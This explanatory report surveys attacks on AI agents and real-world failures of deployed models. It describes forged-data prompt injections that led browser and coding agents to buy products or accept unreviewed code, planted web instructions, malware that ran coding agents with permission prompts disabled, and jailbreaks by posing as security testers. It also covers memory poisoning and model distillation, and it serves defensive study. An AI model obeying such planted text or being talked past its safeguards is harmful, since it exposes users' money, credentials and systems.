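An agent receives the results of its tools as text. An email, for example, arrives as labelled fields separated by punctuation. The mail service fills in some fields, such as the sender's address, and a stranger can write others, such as the body. Ordinary software reads the punctuation by strict rules, but a language model infers where each field begins and ends. An attacker can therefore write an email body that the model mistakes for the end of one message and the start of another from someone the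 user trusts. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. In structured records, the wrong punctuation marks worked about as often as close copies of the real ones. Because the text contains no orders, filters that look for orders miss it, and the agent continues the user's task with false information.

Choi and colleagues tested an attack on browser agents in six products. These agents commonly number the elements of a page in order and click by number. The researchers planted a product review containing text that resembled a harmless button but carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to click the fake button to read more and bought the product instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element a random label that an attacker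 can't predict.

The other two attacks targeted the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. In one, a stranger posted a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, recommending a harmful command as a fix. To the agent, the comment seemed to come from the project's maintainer. In the other, the description of a proposed code change included a fake record of the agent fetching the code and finding something harmless. The agent then accepted the change without reading the real code.

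Most of these products ask the user before they act. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click, but its message didn't identify the element or give a reason, so the user couldn't tell a harmful click from a harmless one. The coding agents displayed their reasoning when they asked to run a command. But they had based this reasoning on the forged facts, such as that the maintainer had suggested the fix or that the code had passed review, so the request looked sensible.

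With these default settings, the coding agents ran no harmful command until the user approved it. A developer could also have caught the second attack by checking the proposed change outside the agent, but Choi and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of having an agent do the review. They didn't test how ordinary users respond, but infer from the messages that people would probably approve. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how many would.

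Asking the user for confirmation seems to reduce the risk. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate flaw in Claude for Chrome that lets another browser extension fake the user's click, start one of nine built-in tasks and so get Claude to read the user's email. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rates its severity as high, rising to critical if the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode.

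Choi and colleagues give success rates only for benchmarks, not for the attacks on products. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forged data worked 31% to 43% of the time in structured records and 33% to 100% on web pages. They also added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. These succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the 935 ordinary injections. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the ordinary injections are a static set that developers have had time to train against, and adaptive ones might do far better.

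| Defence added to the agent | Forged-data attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 0% | 36.5% |

A filter trained to spot injections caught none of the 108 attacks. A second model, which checks whether each action fits the user's request, let 94 through and referred the other 14 to a person, but its stated reason was right in only one of those 14. Random tags make it hard to forge a particular field, but they don't stop an attacker from adding a whole false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a total. CaMeL's basic guarantee covers the agent's plan but not the truth of the data. It stopped every attack only when it also used its strictest setting for tracking where each value came from. In its normal setting, 23.1% of attacks still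 succeeded, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a bug in the tracking.

### Weak links, fixes and small samples

How a product uses its model's output can matter as much as how easy the model is to fool. Attacks that must fool the model every time tend to work less well against the product than against the model alone, while those that need to fool it only once tend to work better. A car that remembers the signs it has detected is therefore harder to keep from registering a real sign but easier to trick with a false one. A second way of making the same decision also protects the system. When Gmail goes by a file's extension, for example, Magika's output no longer affects the result. Attacks did more damage where later parts of the system relied on one model's output without checking it. When Magika sent a file to the wrong scanner, the scanner accepted it, and the coding agents' approval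 requests repeated the agent's mistaken account to the user.

Keeping details secret helped, with little downside, when attackers couldn't look them up or guess them, as with Gmail's key and Atlas's random labels. Attackers could prepare everything in advance when they had a public copy of the production model or when page elements were numbered in order.

Google changed Gmail's model after the tests, so the 13-byte result describes an older version, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the new one without its key. Wang and colleagues told all four car makers about their results but don't report whether C2's maker fixed the fault. Because the car is anonymous, its owners can't find out. Choi told The Hacker News in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack on their agents, but that his team hadn't heard of any finished or planned fix. The outlet knew of no public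 report of malicious use. A fix may cover only one form of an attack. For instance, random labels would stop the false button but can't protect an author's name in plain text.

These tests include too few trials to give reliable failure rates. At 95% confidence, three successes in three trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to run three trials with each sign, and the light would have changed during a much longer session. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but this counts every car that five brands sold. That seems generous, given that C2's stop-sign and speed-limit functions responded differently to the same methods. The test of Gmail's whole pipeline used only one file. When Choi and colleagues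 tested forged web-page data on six models without a defence, the success rates were all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each rate comes from only 15 attacks.

Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so published results probably overstate how often attacks on products succeed. The car study is unusual in reporting 28 failures alongside its two successes.

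## Attacks recorded in the wild

A headline about an attack on an AI agent may describe a researcher's demonstration, a real attacker's attempt, or an attack that did harm. Demonstrations are common. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a report a day in August 2025 on prompt-injection flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Constantin counted four research teams that broke agents within a ten-day period in July 2026. These reports show that a flaw exists, but not that any criminal has used it.

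Companies have studied real attackers by searching the web for planted instructions, setting up decoys and investigating break-ins. Many of these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to make the threat look large.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Google looked for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, the web archive that Graf and colleagues also sampled. Each monthly snapshot contains two to three billion pages. Google first searched for phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Its Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

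Most pages containing these phrases were harmless research papers, blog posts and teaching material about prompt injection. False alarms are a bigger problem when real injections are rare. If one page in a million contained a real injection, a snapshot of 2.5 billion pages would include 2,500 of them. A filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless page in 10,000 would also return 250,000 false alarms, so about 99% of the pages it flagged would be harmless.

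Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and the example Google gave was a site owner's experiment. Several pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete all the files on its user's machine, which Google thinks were unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

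Google's scan found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published this percentage without the underlying counts. The rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 pages to 33, but not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300. The scan counted attempts and didn't measure whether any agent obeyed them.

The scan probably missed the better attacks. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login or forbid crawling, including most social media, and it contains no private email. The first filter would also miss attacks that avoid the familiar phrases, including the kind of forged data that Choi and colleagues used, which contains no instructions.

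In the same week, the security company Forcepoint also published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes hidden or misleading text on ten live sites. Two of the texts were meant to make an AI assistant send money, one to make it reveal a secret key, one to make it delete files and one to make it visit a site's administration page. The other five were meant to redirect the assistant's users, silence the assistant or change what it wrote.

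Sewani concludes that every case ends with an AI agent taking a real action, but he doesn't identify any agent that obeyed or any victim. Several of the texts read like jokes. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is a request to repeat the word "cows", and a third is labelled "AI funnies" in the page's code. The request for a key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. Because some wording recurs across sites, Sewani suspects that attackers share an organised toolkit, but people copying a joke from each other would produce the same pattern.

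The most alarming text gives a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for sending it. An agent could obey only if it had access to a funded account and permission to send that much without asking. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarised both companies' reports by saying the open web was "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. That fairly describes the trend Google reported, but it gives little idea of how many traps were pranks.

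### Payment traps and tools for sale

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* has better evidence of criminal intent. One site posed as documentation for a piece of Python code, and its makers filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking. They used hidden text to tell visiting agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence. An agent that paid, by card or with about 0.0012 ether (a cryptocurrency), would receive a fake key. Zscaler linked ten GitHub code repositories to similar sites.

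It is unclear whether any agent outside a laboratory has paid. The site showed the same payment options to human visitors, so it could make money without fooling an agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media notes they did not match the small amount the site requested. A Zscaler research director told the outlet that the low price may be deliberate, since a few dollars would not trigger fraud alerts and would fall within most agents' spending limits.

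Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it tools for browsing and paying, and tested it with 26 language models. Four of them (15%) paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money and set no spending limit. Some of the models may have few users, so the 15% doesn't measure how likely an agent in use is to pay. A product that asks its user to approve payments could also have stopped the purchase.

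A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing AI systems to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models trusted it when they also had the real site. GPT-5.4 trusted it when it appeared among other sources without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it appeared alone.

Incident databases can misreport tests like this as real losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments by agents and financial losses. However, Zscaler documented agent payments only in its own sandbox.

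Criminals are trying to sell the technique to each other. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes tools advertised on closed forums that add hidden instructions to emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations. Prices start at about $150 a month. Some mail programs add invitations to the calendar automatically, so an assistant may read one that its user never accepted. The advertisements don't show that the tools work, and Proofpoint thinks most criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people remains so effective.

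### What decoys attract

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records what intruders do to it. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of honeypots built to resemble companies' AI systems, including servers that run models, gateways that pass requests to model providers, and agents. The decoys ran on several cloud services in different regions, which helped the team distinguish targeted attacks from general internet scanning. The team had to make the decoys convincing without letting intruders use them to harm anyone else.

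Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoy systems. Many exploited ordinary software flaws in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. One flaw became public on 10 April 2026, and attackers were trying to exploit it within five days. Over six weeks, the decoys received nearly 600 requests aimed at that flaw, from eight internet addresses. Almost 3,000 more, from just over 20 addresses, targeted a different flaw that could reveal the passwords for every AI service a company uses. More than a third of the recorded attempts therefore came from about 30 addresses, so there may have been rather few attackers.

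Other intruders wanted the computing power. One group used a decoy to run its own team of agents after its paid credit ran out. Another intruder connected an autonomous hacking agent to a decoy and aimed it at a French shopping site, with orders to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

None of the attacks that Zenity describes is a prompt injection. Attackers may prefer software flaws, which give more predictable results. But the decoys were also unlikely to attract indirect injection, because it works through a user who asks an agent to read something, and the decoys had no such users. An intruder who can already send commands to an unprotected model also has little need to trick it.

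### Incidents in which harm followed

A break-in at Cline, which makes a popular coding agent, apparently began with a prompt injection. The company used an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could take over the agent with text in a report's title, then use storage the agent shared with the release process to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. He made the flaw public in February 2026. Cline switched the agent off, but one publishing credential stayed valid.

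About a week later, an attacker published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours. The attacker could have installed anything, and because OpenClaw is legitimate software, the damage was small by comparison. Cline withdrew the version, revoked the credential and stopped relying on long-lived credentials to publish releases.

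In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated GitHub checks for Nx, a software build tool. They stole the credential for publishing Nx and released versions containing malware. Once on a developer's machine, the malware looked for the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q and instructed them to search for passwords and keys. It started them with their permission prompts turned off, so they could read whatever the developer could.

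The malware then posted the data it had found to public repositories under the victims' accounts, exposing more than 2,000 separate secrets. The malicious versions were available for about five hours. Nx's maintainers replaced the stolen credential and tightened the rules for publishing. Because the malware also collected passwords by ordinary means, nobody knows how much the agents added to the damage.

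A third case did not cause serious harm. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md for instructions on how to work on a project. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company Forever Security found one on a customer's computer, disguised as engineering notes. It contained instructions for agents to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. The file was in the Downloads folder, where websites can save some types of file without a click, but the investigators could not establish how it got there. They reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code. There is no flaw to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files, so the investigators advise users to keep approval prompts on and never to start an agent in the Downloads folder.

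Attackers have also jailbroken agents to use them against other people. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations at once. The group had jailbroken the agent by posing as security testers, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic said a few of the break-ins succeeded before it closed the accounts.

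In 2026, a criminal group called CyberCartel reportedly used the same pretext, telling AI models it was an authorised red team, in attacks on banks and payment companies in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* bases its account on an investigation by Straiker, a security start-up. When a model refused, the group used attack code written in advance. Straiker found a database with thousands of stolen records, including passwords. Anthropic revoked the credential the group had been using, and xAI, which makes Grok, began an investigation.

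Reports disagree on the size of the CyberCartel campaign. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says in its headline that the group stole data from over 400 institutions. Business Today says that the group targeted 400, and that nobody has independently verified how many it broke into. Outsiders can't check because the banks remain anonymous.

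In both jailbreak cases, the attack didn't depend on the victims using AI. A bank that bans agents from its own network is still exposed to agents that other people have jailbroken, and it can't fix the weakness in the model that the attackers exploited.

### Evading detectors and identity checks

Evasion has a longer history outside language models. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers mostly rely on simple tricks and knowledge of their target. Part of its evidence is 100 phishing pages whose makers had used techniques such as cropping or blurring images against a commercial detector.

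Those pages were about 2% of the ones the detector had marked uncertain. That share can't be converted into a rate for phishing in general, because the sample excluded pages that fooled the detector completely and pages it caught with confidence. Analysts might also have missed changes that attackers made by computing gradients, if the changes were too faint to notice. So although the study is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, it is weaker evidence that they use only simple tricks.

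One man was accused of wearing wigs to evade ID.me's face recognition. A more recent attack combined evasion with injection. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on injections found on the web in early 2026. Proofpoint describes one of them as a scam page with hidden instructions meant to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. The scammer didn't need to search for a weak point in the reviewer's decision boundary, because the reviewer could read a request to approve the page.

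Surveys of practitioners give some idea of how many attacks go unseen. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that 25 lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. Such an organisation could record an evasion attack as an ordinary error. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues questioned 139 practitioners about attacks and found no feature of an organisation that predicted its exposure to threats. Both studies had small samples and predate the widespread use of agents.

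### Biasing what assistants remember

Some of the best-documented poisoning comes from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. These buttons are links that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already typed in. Besides a request to summarize the page, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. The assistant receives the whole prompt as if its user had written it, so a defence that separates the user's words from outside content might not help.

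Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 companies. The companies included health and financial businesses and one security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were written to store complete advertisements in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that marketers promote as a way to get AI systems to mention a company's site, so a company can adopt it by installing a plugin.

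Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how often the instruction stayed in memory. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier. The harms it describes, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft has documented that poisoning attempts are common, but their success rate is unknown and the harm to each victim is probably small. Users can limit the damage by checking what their assistant has stored and deleting anything they don't recognise.

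OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), another AI-generated entry, wrongly gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies.

### Copying models on a large scale

In February 2026, two developers said rivals were using their models' answers to train copies, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

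| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on politically sensitive topics that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Resellers supplied much of the access, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replacing any that Anthropic banned. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

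Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic already supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and it uses the case to argue for them. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation in the context of an industry where distillation is standard practice. Anthropic calls the method legitimate when developers apply it to their own models.

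Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes smaller extraction campaigns, including one that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google says its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributes the extraction cases to private companies and researchers around the world. During 2025, it saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks, though those groups used Gemini to research their targets and write code.

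Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. Neither Google nor Anthropic measured how much a copy gained from the answers, though the copiers in Anthropic's case succeeded in collecting millions of replies. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the risk falls mainly on model developers rather than users.

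### Why no attack rate follows

Calculating how often attacks succeed requires knowing how many took place. Calculating the risk to one deployed system also requires knowing how many times similar systems were exposed, for instance by opening a page or email from a stranger. None of the scans and investigations above includes that number. Cline's case is one incident, but nobody has counted how many companies let an agent with similar permissions read public reports.

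Even the number of incidents is uncertain, because an attack appears in the records only if somebody notices it and then makes it public:

published incidents = successful attacks × share noticed × share of those made public

Estimates of the total number of successful attacks depend on how many victims notice and publish. Suppose 20 incidents become public in a year. If victims notice half of all successful attacks and publish half of those, there were 80 attacks. If they notice one in 20 and publish one in ten of those, there were 4,000. Neither pair of assumptions is absurd, since a false memory in a shopping assistant may never be discovered, while a malicious software release tends to attract attention within hours.

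The share of attacks that becomes public also varies by type, so the mix of published cases is a poor guide to the mix of real ones. Banks have reasons to keep quiet about lost customer data, security companies have reasons to publish new techniques they discover, and model developers choose which campaigns against their products to describe. One investigation can also generate several news stories and database entries, as Straiker's did, which can be mistaken for separate events.

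Trends in reported attacks are also hard to interpret, because more companies search for injections now than two years ago and reports would increase even if attackers did nothing new. Google avoids this problem by repeating the same scan on successive snapshots, so its 32% figure is more useful than a count of news reports, even though the totals are missing. To produce a comparable figure for harm, operators would have to record every case in which an agent followed injected instructions, and how often it read untrusted content and behaved normally.

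## Field failures without an attacker

Hospitals know how many patients a model has scored and can usually find out later which of them were ill. Medical field studies can therefore report failure rates, which can't be calculated from the records of real attacks. These studies can also help explain why a model did worse in use than in its developer's tests. The input data may be worse, the patients sicker or the staff busier, or the developer may have measured the wrong thing.

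### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Under Thailand's older screening process, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the photos to a specialist, who typically replied within one or two weeks. Google built a deep-learning system to read the photos on the spot, and described it as more than 90% accurate. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 photos from the Thai screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

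Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They found that the nurses' photos often fell short of the quality the model required. Nurses had to photograph many patients quickly, often in poor light. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, and each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said the clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours.

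At first, every patient whose photo the system rejected had to see a specialist, often at another clinic on another day. Suppose the system can't read the photos of 20% of healthy patients and wrongly refers 5% of the rest. If it also refers everyone whose photo it can't read, it sends 24% of healthy patients to a specialist. A test that used only readable photos would give a rate of 5%.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. This cut unnecessary journeys without any change to the model. A change in inputs caused the problem, and most of the failure was in the system around the model. The model rejected dark or blurred photos, as its designers intended, but they had apparently not allowed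 for how many there would be.

The model remained accurate on patients. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, possibly in the same trial that Beede's fieldwork accompanied. Judged against the diagnoses of a specialist panel, the system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while the retina specialists who checked its work detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it.

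Google helped fund that study, which excluded patients whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines suspected disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight. So the 91.4% is good evidence that the model can recognise the disease in an ordinary clinic, but it doesn't measure how often patients with healthy eyes will make unnecessary trips.

Clinics outside Thailand also produce unusable photos. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that in a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, photos from nine primary-care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. All the camera operators had been trained. One of the researchers told The Hospitalist that some had probably been rushed, out of practice or no longer interested, and that clinics would have to keep checking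 each photographer's work. A developer could improve the model without solving that problem.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that gives each hospital patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

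*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. It found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

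The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and caught 843, so only about 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught. Only 183 were treated late, and these are the patients an early warning is supposed to help.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's definition of sepsis. During development, Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it, such as by ordering antibiotics or tests. A model can do well on that measure by detecting signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had stepped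 in.

Much of this fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 could have appeared even if the patients and hospitals had been identical to Epic's, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what to measure. A shift in population matters too. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer, and more patients with several illnesses at once.

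### Its successor in use

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and lets each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, collecting scores as soon as each system switched to it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and its AUC in the field was 0.82 to 0.92. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases they analysed.

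| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who develop sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The last column counts patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had a blood count for them. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. At Michigan, the other patients made up 69.9% of sepsis cases, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. Hospitals differ in how fast they draw and test blood, so this weakness depends on their procedures as well as on the model.

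The thresholds vary even more than the AUCs. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its analysed cases, and probably far fewer. The researchers think the model is better at spotting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops during a long stay, which is more common at large referral hospitals like Michigan's. They advise each hospital to run its own check.

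The alerts were live during the study, which may have inflated the model's measured performance, because cultures and antibiotics that a doctor orders in response to an alert help the case count as sepsis. But the sepsis rate at each site stayed close to its earlier level, so the effect was probably small.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by testing the second version while clinicians couldn't see its scores. The study analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that had not yet adjusted the model to their own patients. Scoring the model per patient, as most medical studies do, gave an AUC of 0.86, which matches Epic's figure. There were about six false alerts for every true one.

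Per-patient scoring uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or over the whole stay if the patient never developed it. It therefore ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Half the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave little time for a false alarm. Because of these problems, Tuttle and colleagues repeated the analysis hour by hour, testing whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

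Many hospitals temporarily mute the alarm after it goes off. With eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm can silence a correct one later. This figure may understate the alarm's value, since a doctor who saw the early alarm may already be watching the patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got higher AUCs, 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Their sites had adjusted the model to local patients, and Tuttle's team compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which is harder than distinguishing new arrivals from patients on their tenth day.

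The second version is a real improvement, and its ability to rank patients by risk held up when it moved from Epic's tests to the wards. The alarm built around it is weaker. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives, which depends on whether staff who have seen 20 false alarms still respond to the next one.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi drove past a bus's extended stop arm while students were on the other side of the bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by that July and were adding about two million a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

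Waymo's self-driving cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. Officials in Texas counted at least 19 cases after the start of the school year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for 3,000 Vehicles* (2025). By January, Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the count in Austin at 20. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after installing new software on all of them by 17 November. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

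The filing NHTSA published covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release. An update may have introduced the fault, in which case rerunning saved school-bus tests before the August release might have caught it. Or the dates may just reflect which software was running when schools began to complain.

The fix did not end the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports. The agency, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, said it opened the query because most of the incidents came after the date of the fix.

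The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. Schools were open for about three months between the start of term and the fix, and for about nine months between the fix and the query. If the fix had achieved nothing and Waymo's cars had met buses at a constant rate, about three-quarters of the incidents would have come afterwards. If only slightly more than half did, the fix could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents. To find out, the agency would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed.

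An overall safety record is weak evidence about a fault like this. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's statement on the recall, in which Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That could be true even if the cars handle stopped school buses badly, because encounters with them make up a tiny share of the miles driven.

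### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* (2026), the software could recognise standing water and slow down, but on faster roads it would still drive into the water. The school-bus cases look similar, since Waymo said the cars had initially slowed or stopped and then carried on. In both, the car seems to have noticed the hazard and then made the wrong decision, so a test of the vision model alone could have missed the problem. With the buses, though, the car may instead have lost track of the signal after stopping.

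Waymo's immediate remedy for floods was to restrict where and when its cars drive. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company tightened the weather limits and changed the maps on the day of the incident. These restrictions make the cars less likely to encounter a flood but don't change how they behave in one. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when the recall became public in May.

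Another recall followed in June 2026, after some Waymo robotaxis drove onto closed freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports 3,871 recalled vehicles and at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Waymo had stopped using freeways the month before while it worked on the software.

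In November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, again because cars had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other recall that day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. It is unclear whether the summer's fix failed or the new incidents involved a different kind of closure. Either way, Waymo had not solved the general problem of closed lanes by the time its cars returned to the freeway.

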